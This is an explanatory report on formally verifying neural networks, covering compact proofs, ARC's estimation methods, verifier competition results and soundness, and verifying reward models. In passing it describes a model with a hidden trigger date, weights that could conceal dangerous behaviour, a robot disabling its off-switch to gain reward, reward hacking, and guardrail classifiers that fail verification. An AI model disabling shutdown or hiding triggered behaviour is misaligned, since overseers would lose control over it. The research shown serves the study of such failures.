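Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm people can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used it to shorten proofs about 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each transformer has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

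They set out to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all 16.8 million possible sequences that a model gets right. This differs from the earlier kinds of claim. A bound of 95% allows the model to fail on up to one sequence in 20 and doesn't identify which ones, but it applies to the original network and accounts for every possible input.

The team found that the transformers use an attention layer to give each of the four numbers a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. The largest number therefore usually dominates, and the model copies it to the output.

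Each proof combines a program that calculates a bound from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic the program does. They devised 102 strategies, and the table shows four.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
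| Cubic: run only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: treat parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof runs the model only on sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the sequence 5, 40, 9, 12, it checks arrangements of 40, 12 and 5 and arrangements of 40, 12 and 9. The effect of several smaller numbers is a weighted mixture of their separate effects, so if the model is correct on all of these simpler sequences, it is also correct on the full one.

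The sub-cubic proofs save more work by finding the worst case for each part of the model separately. Like interval arithmetic, this loses information when the parts depend on the same variable. The correction for this loss moves the average effect of the shared variable from one part into the other before finding the worst cases. It doubled the proved accuracy in the experiment.

The case for using interpretability in this way is that the alternatives need rapidly increasing amounts of computation as sequences get longer. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would have to run the model on about 10^36 sequences. The computation for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the sequence length, but this proof is possible only because someone knows how the parts of the model fit together. Gross and colleagues also found that an accurate explanation helps even when the length of the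 proof stays the same. When proofs approximated the attention rule by its main pattern, the bounds were tighter for models that followed this pattern more closely.

### How small errors add up

No explanation in the study matched a network exactly, and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose that 100 small errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, feed into one output. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically around 0.1. Unless someone can prove that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 1.

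In Gross and colleagues' work, the attention rule comes from multiplying several matrices together and has one simple pattern plus a small remainder. When they simplified each matrix separately to save work, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious problem for larger models, which have many more parts to combine.

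Later work supports both sides. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) cites a 2025 study of networks trained on a mathematical task in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. It also tackles another obstacle, that people had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. The team used a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. They worked out a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, in which the error bound after each layer is:

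new bound = K × previous bound + error added by this layer

K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the recipe gave a useful bound for a single layer of one type but not for the whole model.

Part of the problem is that several features affect each neuron. The team trained crosscoders to concentrate on one feature per neuron, which raised the main feature's share from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoders still reconstructed the model's activity almost as accurately. This should shrink the error terms, but it has not yet produced a useful proof for a full model.

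Verifiers can also measure how accurate an explanation is. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activity in one layer as a short list of features with readable labels. In one example, a minor change to the wording of a request about culturing a pathogen changed the top features to ones about workplace culture. For GPT-2, an early language model, Ladner and Althoff bounded how much the autoencoder's version of a layer's activity can differ from the actual activity within a region around each input.

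The gap grew in later layers. The attacks found larger errors there too, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Training with a verifier in the loop cut the bound by about 90% at one layer. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases after a single synonym swap. The method also checks each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

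### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs project, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, and it is hard to prove that a pattern does not exist.

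ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which produces a best estimate instead of a guaranteed bound. It assumes that parts of the network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. People reason this way when they guess that one in ten digits of π is a zero. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. But the method is not sound, because a connection nobody has noticed can make the estimate wrong.

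ARC compares explanations by counting how much surprise they leave. For example, suppose a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs outputs "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, this is 256 bits of surprise, one for each case. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which usually outputs "true", reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other reduces it to 23. Those 23 bits all describe the pattern, and no other surprise remains because "A or not A" is always true. This explanation is a proof, but a good heuristic explanation does not have to be one.

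The main use ARC has in mind is estimating the probability of rare disasters. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a failure that ordinary testing might never trigger. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. Their method tracks, layer by layer, the averages of the neurons' values, how the values vary together, and some finer statistics. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100 for the same amount of computation. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it did even better on rare events, sometimes coming within 30% of the true probability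 for events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure.

These networks had random weights, however, and ARC expects trained ones to be much harder because training creates structure that the estimate has to include. It is also unclear whether an algorithm could always find this structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by a researcher at ARC, notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous behaviour in this way, studying the finished network would not be enough. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it appears during training, but does not yet have a general method.

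This is difficult even for very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters and worked out what several of its 16 neurons do, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random sampling does.

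## How large a network can be verified, and how reliable are the verdicts?

Verifiers have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, even though ARC's researchers could not fully explain one with 432. This is possible because proving that a network gives one photograph the same label when a few pixels change is much easier than explaining everything the network does.

### From one million parameters to 138 million

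In 2018, Leike and colleagues wrote that verified models had passed a million parameters, citing the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues and a paper in which Wong, Kolter and others scaled up their own approach. Both papers dealt mainly with image classifiers, and a typical result was a proof that no tiny change to one image's pixels could alter its label. A proof about a policy usually has to cover a much wider range of inputs, so verified policies of practical size were further off than the parameter count suggested.

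*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on an annual competition between verifiers, lists the size of the networks and the number of queries each tool settled. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on nine of the 25 sets of queries. "Refuted" means it found a counterexample.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
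|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Generated road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Artificial "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small pictures, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
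| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Lyapunov condition for a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Each of the 18 queries about VGG-16 starts from one photograph. Some allow only one pixel to change, and others allow all 150,528 colour values to change within a set limit. The 17 proofs therefore cover only 17 photographs and the permitted changes to them.

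The share of queries left unsettled depends partly on how the queries were chosen. For the three sets of small images, the designers removed the queries that plain CROWN could already prove, which makes the verifier look weaker than it is. A tool can also settle a query by finding a counterexample rather than proving the property. The set with the most inputs, 1.2 million, contains six queries, and all six were settled this way.

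In July 2026, 13 tools competed and α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, settled 3,108. VGG-16 was still the largest network in the list that Ladner and colleagues published.

The 94% partly reflects how easy many of the queries are. Almost a third of them concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. SuperSimple, a baseline entrant that runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits the problem, still settled 1,551 queries. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Most of the known violations were easy to find, while most of the proofs seem to have needed a more elaborate search.

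The 2026 competition also introduced a file format in which a property can refer to more than one network, which is useful for learned specifications. For example, to check that a car slows down whenever a detector g recognises a stop sign, as Xie and colleagues wanted, a developer has to describe both g and the policy f. With the older format, developers had to merge such networks into one before a verifier could read them.

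### Why the number of parameters misleads

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. In 2025, five of the seven tools settled all 32 queries about them. With so few inputs, a verifier can divide X into small squares until its bounds are tight. Halving the range of every input once produces four parts for two inputs, 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and about 10^925 for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image.

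Developers sometimes reduce the number of inputs by placing another network in front of the one they want to verify. In one benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark's designers attached a generator, a network that produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent other changes in the scene. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 queries in 2025. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so part of the specification is learned.

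The size of X matters just as much. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise objects in indoor scenes as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 queries, but they cover only tiny movements, such as a shift of up to a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of up to 0.00025 degrees. A robot driving through the room would move much further between two pictures.

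In the queries about safety certificates, by contrast, X is the whole state space of the controlled system, within fixed limits. The networks in these queries are more than 30,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they were harder for some tools to verify. PyRAT, a verifier that finished third in 2025, settled 14 of the 18 VGG-16 queries (78%) but only 8 of the 12 certificate queries (67%).

Another influence is the number of unstable ReLUs, the ones that can be either active or inactive within X. A tool called ReluSplitter makes this visible by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable nodes. Suppose a node's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that the node simply passes z on. A rewritten network could compute the same value as:

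z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both of these ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation would allow the right-hand side to reach 2.5, so the verifier may have to split where it previously didn't need to. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of a set of queries that included networks rewritten by ReluSplitter, and the next best tool settled 35%.

The way developers train a network can matter more for verification than its size or the size of X. Verifiable training includes a verifier's bound in the training loss, which usually makes the finished network easier to verify. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 2,994. Those timeouts alone would take about 35 days if the queries ran one after another.

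The table shows the four networks that classify small pictures into ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the label.

| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 brightness levels | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
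| 2 brightness levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 brightness levels | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 brightness levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

With changes of up to eight levels, X is much larger, yet the verifier timed out less often, presumably because Kaulen had trained those networks to withstand larger changes. That training also made their ordinary accuracy much lower. The first two rows also show that a verifier's limits can distort a comparison. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every query that timed out had held, it would have led by 74.6% to 72.6%.

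Attention layers, which are central to transformers, are hard to verify for a different reason. They multiply values calculated from the input by weights that also depend on the input, and a relaxation easily loses the connection between the two factors. For example, if both factors equal x, and x is in [−1, 1], their product is x², which is never negative, but interval arithmetic allows any product from −1 to 1. This helps explain why α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 transformer queries unsettled, although each pixel could change by only one brightness level. The designers had already limited the transformers to two or three layers and replaced a standard component to make verification easier.

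Verifying a policy also takes longer when the run has more steps, which is why whiRL ran out of time on nine steps of a policy with only 48 neurons.

### How this compares with the policies people use

Small controllers can now be verified. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu queries, which had taken Reluplex days in 2017, with a time limit of about two minutes per query.

Language models are much further from being verifiable. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. It also consists largely of attention layers, and its users can type whatever they like, so a useful input set X would have to cover more than a small region around one input.

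The competition's sentence classifiers illustrate the gap. An existing, unverified language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that takes the list as input, such as one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. To construct the input set X, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways and took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the resulting lists.

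In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these queries, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the other 647. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also do not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

### How often is "proved" wrong?

Verifiers can contain bugs. The table gives the number of incorrect results for the seven tools that competed in both 2025 and 2026. The organisers scored the 2025 competition twice, first accepting only counterexamples that exactly violated the property on their own machines, and then also accepting ones that missed violating it by up to a millionth.

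| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they do not directly measure soundness. Agate, a newcomer in 2026, had 955 incorrect results that year, and its developer blamed its poor results partly on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. SobolBox is unsound by design, because it infers that a property holds from samples and a search for extreme outputs. The queries and scoring rules changed between the two years, so the table does not show whether any tool became more or less reliable.

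The totals can also count false proofs as correct, because a false proof earns points if no tool finds the violation. Comparing tools is less informative when they share code. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause wrong verdicts from both.

In 2025, on the same 200 queries about small images with 100 classes, α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples and NNV reported 190 proofs. If all 29 counterexamples are real, at most 171 of the properties hold, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be false. Under exact scoring, both tools still received full credit, and NNV came first on this benchmark. With the tolerance, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. NNV's developers say that one of their methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

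### Benchmarks with known answers

Some benchmarks avoid the problem because their designers know the right answers in advance. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random logic puzzles, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Its designer encoded each puzzle as a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, using a construction much like the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT answered 59, all correctly, while SobolBox answered ten correctly and 33 incorrectly. These results are reassuring for the top three tools, but the networks are so simple that the test would not reveal a bug in the code for convolutions or attention.

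SoundnessBench uses a network with convolutional layers and hides counterexamples where standard gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. All 50 properties in the 2025 version were false, so any reported proof indicated a bug in the verifier. NeuralSAT found 30 of the counterexamples but reported 12 proofs. CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but its developers had designed the benchmark, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence of its reliability.

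Even here, exact scoring missed the mistakes. CORA gained 180 points for its 18 proofs under the exact rule but lost 2,700 points for them once the organisers allowed the tolerance. After both the 2025 and 2026 competitions, the organisers said they would explore using the known answers to score such cases.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

VNN-COMP 2025 has two sets of scores because some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) explained this to the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* and added that the choice of rule only swapped fifth and sixth place.

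The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add terms can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors may add up a layer's weighted inputs in different orders. An output extremely close to the limit in the specification can therefore fall on one side of it on the developer's computer and on the other side on the organisers'.

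A tolerance solves this problem but can cause a correct proof to be counted as an error. Suppose a property forbids outputs of 0 or more, and the network's highest possible output is −0.00005. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that produces this output would count as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property would lose points. PyRAT's two errors in 2025 may be of this kind, because its developers designed it to account for rounding in its own calculations and the errors appeared only with the tolerance.

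For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that runs the network and required every counterexample to lie exactly within X. A counterexample whose output violates the property exactly counts as correct and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since results close to the limit may still depend on details of the machine.

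More generally, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a proof about a network using exact arithmetic does not necessarily hold for the floating-point program that people run.

### Proofs that another program can check

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, can test itself for bugs with little computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the bounds it has calculated. A value outside those bounds reveals an error, but the test can't rule out errors. ACT still had ten incorrect results in 2026.

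A stronger remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Marabou 2.0 does. If the verifier has split the problem into cases, the proof needs a contradiction for each one. Take the small Reluplex network again, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1] and the claim that y never reaches 1.5. If y did reach 1.5, then for x ≥ 0, y − x would have to be both 0 and at least 0.5, as before. For x ≤ 0, the same is true of y + x.

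The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each equation follows from the network, and that each equation contradicts the bounds. This check doesn't depend on why the verifier chose this split. The checker does no searching, so it can be a much shorter program than the verifier, and a bug in the verifier cannot make the checker accept a false proof. The checker can also use exact fractions, which were too slow for Reluplex's search.

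The same idea could work for bound propagation, where any permitted choice of slopes and multipliers gives a valid bound. The verifier would record the values it used for each part of the problem, and the checker would repeat one backward pass per part, rounding every bound so that it stays valid.

The work of producing and checking a proof depends mainly on how often the verifier splits the problem, since the proof needs an entry for every part. In the largest quadrotor test by Zhou and colleagues, the search involved about 1.5 billion parts. If each entry took one kilobyte, the proof would fill 1.5 terabytes, and the checker would have to process all of it. Recording the proof also slows the search, though some of that work can be useful, as when PICID learns clauses from Marabou's proofs.

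A checker would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, much of whose code an AI system wrote. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in 2026, but a user who wanted more assurance could check its proofs instead of reading its code. The checker would still need the right network and specification. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. In 2026, it still accepted a verdict of "proved" without a proof.

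## What can be proved about a learned reward function?

A reward model is a neural network with one output, the score, so the tools that verify policies can also check reward models. Developers may train many policies on the same reward model, so a flaw in its scores can affect all of them.

### Writing down the property

Suppose the hospital robot's reward model has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. One is the robot's progress towards its goal, p, and the other is the force of any collision, h. The simplest property is a limit on the score:

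**for all p and h in [0, 1], −10 ≤ r(p, h) ≤ 10**

This limit rules out extreme scores that could dominate training, but it does not show which behaviour scores higher. Human comparisons determine a reward function only up to a constant (*Margin Adaptive DPO*, 2025), so adding 100 to every score would break the limit without changing any comparison.

Properties that compare two scores are more informative. For example, the score should never rise when a stated harm increases:

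**for all p, h and h′ in [0, 1] with h′ ≥ h, r(p, h′) ≤ r(p, h)**

To check this, a verifier joins two copies of the network into a larger one that outputs r(p, h′) − r(p, h), then tries to prove that this output is never above zero. Suppose training has produced the following reward model:

r(p, h) = p − 2h + 3·ReLU(h − 0.8)

A harder collision lowers the score until h = 0.8, where the score is p − 1.6. The score then rises to p − 1.4 at h = 1. A flaw like this could easily remain after training if the people giving feedback saw few violent collisions. The verifier would return h = 0.8 and h′ = 1 as a counterexample.

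Without the last term the property holds, but interval arithmetic on each copy separately would still allow a difference of 3. To prove the property, the verifier has to track the p that both copies share, which cancels out and leaves a difference of −2(h′ − h).

For smooth networks, a tool can check the slope of a single copy instead. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) calculates the slope at chosen points and bounds how quickly it can change. If the slope at one point is −0.5 and can change by at most 5 per unit of distance, it stays negative everywhere within 0.1 of that point. The property holds if such neighbourhoods cover all of X. ReLU networks need a different method because their slopes jump.

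Two other useful properties also compare copies. The score should change by at most some small δ when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of the walls. And in every state s, disabling the off-switch should never score higher than leaving it alone:

r(s, disable) ≤ r(s, leave alone)

Existing tools can handle properties like these when the network is small and its inputs are physical quantities. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) does something similar for a learned value function, a network whose single output describes which states a system can reach. It alternates between training the network and checking it, as researchers do with learned Lyapunov functions, until a solver proves the network is accurate enough everywhere.

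### Why a verified reward does not give a verified policy

The off-switch property can hold even when the best policy disables the switch. Suppose someone is about to turn the robot off. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it earns 0 now and nothing afterwards. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 point now but can then earn 1 point on each of another 20 steps. The reward model satisfies the property, because −1 is less than 0. But a policy that maximises total reward will disable the switch, because doing so earns 19 points in total rather than 0.

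Nayebi (2025) proved a broader result of this kind in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Among other things, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and otherwise does its job. No single reward function guarantees all of these behaviors in every environment of a class where shutdown earns 0 reward, some disasters earn positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its own reward.

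Nayebi's alternative scores five things separately: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the one-step version, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can meet the conditions if the task score stays between −1 and 1. If the learned total is never off by more than 0.01 and the agent plans perfectly, the chance of a safety failure is at most about 9%.

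That guarantee depends on the largest error over all possible histories. The abstract refers to mean squared error, which is a weaker requirement. A verifier can't bound the largest error without a correct reward function to compare against. The version for many steps is more restrictive. Its conditions can hold only if the discount factor, which multiplies a reward for each step of delay, is below 1/9, whereas reinforcement learning often uses values around 0.99.

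A reward model can also fail a check without causing any bad behaviour. Suppose a developer changes a reward function to add 9 points for entering a corridor, subtract 1 for each further step inside, and subtract 10 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that enters, stays for one step and leaves gains 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0 extra points. The changes cancel out however long it stays, so the best policy is the same as before. But a rule that entering the corridor must never earn points might hold for the original function and fail for the new one.

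Researchers call this change potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues it along with other changes that don't affect which policies are best, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The paper also shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited.

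Finally, the trained policy may not maximise the reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. If the target was always at the far end of the corridor during training, the robot may have learned to drive to the far end, and would then drive past a target placed halfway, even if the reward model scores this correctly. A policy that does maximise the score may instead exploit errors in the reward model that the verified properties don't cover.

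### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, studied when a short test can connect an agent's reward function to its behaviour. They compared it to a driving test that a person could give to any robot. The person's reward function R is the standard, and a robot with policy π is aligned to within ε if, in every state s:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

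V*(s) is the highest total reward under R that any policy could earn from s, and V^π(s) is what the robot's policy earns. If ε is zero, the robot must behave optimally by the person's standard.

The exact test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses an action that maximises its own total reward. It also assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. In one of the team's examples, a robot crosses an island where the goal adds 50 points, each land square subtracts 1, and each water square subtracts 50.

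Suppose the robot can reach the goal over four land squares, or by a short cut over one land square and one water square. Ignoring discounting, the land route wins if:

3·w_land − w_water > 0

The person's weights give −3 + 50 = 47. A robot with weights of −0.1 for land and −5 for water gets 4.7 and passes, although its weights are quite different from the person's. A robot with weights of −1 for land and −2 for water gets −1, so it would take the shortcut through the water.

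The full test contains an inequality like this for every state and every pair of a best action and a worse one. Each compares the discounted feature totals that follow from the two actions. Brown and colleagues collect the differences in a matrix Δ, so that a robot with weights w′ passes if:

Δw′ > 0

Many of the inequalities are redundant, and a linear program can remove them. For the island, two questions about which of two routes the robot prefers were enough. The inequalities have to be strict because otherwise a robot whose weights are all zero, and which is therefore indifferent between all routes, could count as rational while driving into the water.

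The tester can use the same test for every robot without working out what each one would do. If the robot can report its reward weights, one query is enough. Otherwise, the tester can ask for the robot's reward in a set of states, with no more states than features, and solve for the weights, or ask the robot to compare routes.

Under these assumptions, passing guarantees that the robot is aligned, but an aligned robot can still fail. Suppose the person considers two actions equally good. A robot that strongly prefers one of them and ranks the other below a bad action can fail, even though it would never take the bad action.

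If the tester can only watch what the robot does, no finite test is exact. A robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten questions right. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing informative states in which to ask the robot for an action. In random grid worlds, the tests based on weights or route preferences made no mistakes. The best action-based method was nearly perfect but occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

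The researchers also tested a simulated driving task in which the tester couldn't state a reward function and only compared pairs of trajectories. With a simulated tester, one test with perfect accuracy needed six of the 100 questions the tester had answered. In a pilot study with the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. That figure is unreliable because they decided which reward functions were truly aligned by looking at one trajectory for each and judging whether it seemed reasonable.

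Another result covers every environment with the same states and reward function. The tester builds two artificial environments in which the robot can either stay where it is or gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The robot should stay if the gamble has a 55% chance of the best state, and gamble if the chance is 65%. If it does both, it values that state between 0.55 and 0.65. Brown and colleagues call this a two-query test, but each query requires the robot's entire policy, meaning its choice in every state.

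The test can establish that a robot would behave well if it maximised its reward function, but someone would still have to verify that the trained network's policy does so.

### Reward models for language

There is little work that proves anything about the reward models used to train language models, and the closest results cover only the last layer. These reward models usually have the form:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

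Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h is a large transformer that turns them into a list of numbers. The last layer is linear, with weights w and constant b, so it is easy to analyse.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this to measure how fragile a training signal is. In the kind of training they studied, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. The team calculated how far w can move before a response switches from above average to below:

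radius = |score − average score| / ‖features − average features‖

If a response scores 0.6 above average and its features are a distance of 3 from the average features, the radius is 0.2. The training method gives less weight to responses with a small radius, and in most of the team's tests it produced better responses than the methods it was compared with. But the radius covers only changes to w, not changes to the text, and a large radius doesn't show that the score is right.

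Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, verified the last layer of guardrail classifiers, which resemble reward models but score how harmful a prompt is. They ran 10,000 known harmful prompts through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting features. Because the layer is linear, it is easy to find the corner of a box with the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

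None of the three classifiers passed, including one based on Llama-3.1-8B that had classified 98.5% of 200 test prompts correctly. Nobody can turn the failing corner back into a prompt, so it may not correspond to any real text. But some of the harmful prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds. A box that contains such a prompt is certain to fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed the problem.

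Verifying the whole network is much harder. Kezins and colleagues note that bounds become too loose to be useful as they pass through a deep transformer. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Because text is discrete, a program can in principle check every input up to some length. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A token is a word or a piece of one. The smallest model scored "LOVE" at 4.56, "love" at 4.34 and "Love" at 4.28, so it would violate a rule that capitalisation may change the score by at most 0.1.

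The check is as conclusive as a proof for that question and answers of one token. But a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion answers of two tokens and 10^54 of ten, so for longer text researchers can search for failures but can't rule them out. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found poor responses that a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored highly. *reWordBench* (2025) tests whether scores survive rewording.

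Some recent guarantees are narrower than they sound. *VeriBound* (2026) gives a statistical bound on the average error of reward models that score individual steps of reasoning, so rare inputs can still have badly wrong scores. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains computer-checked proofs that a learned reward model's preferences are consistent under stated conditions. For example, if the model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Any model that gives each response a single fixed score has this property, however bad its scores are.

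Even with a much faster verifier, developers would still have to decide what to prove. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that reward models shift the alignment problem to the specification. The robot's reward model had collision force as an input, so the formula could express "harm" as a number. A language model's reward model receives only text. To state that its score never rises with harm, someone has to define which of two texts is more harmful, which in practice probably means training another model to judge.

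## What does a proof establish when the specification was learned?

When a trained model supplies the specification, a correct proof shows that the policy meets the model's version of the requirement. The proof's value depends on where the model is wrong and how often the policy reaches those situations. The easiest case to analyse is when developers train the policy and the specification separately. Training then does not push the policy towards the model's errors, although the policy may still encounter them.

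### Recognising the inputs a rule applies to

Xie and colleagues tested the idea behind their stop-sign detector on simpler tasks, using handwritten digits and German traffic signs. In one test, they trained a detector for a single class and required a classifier to output that class whenever the detector output "yes". On the traffic signs, the verifier proved that every classifier met this requirement. On the digits, it timed out once and found a counterexample in every other case.

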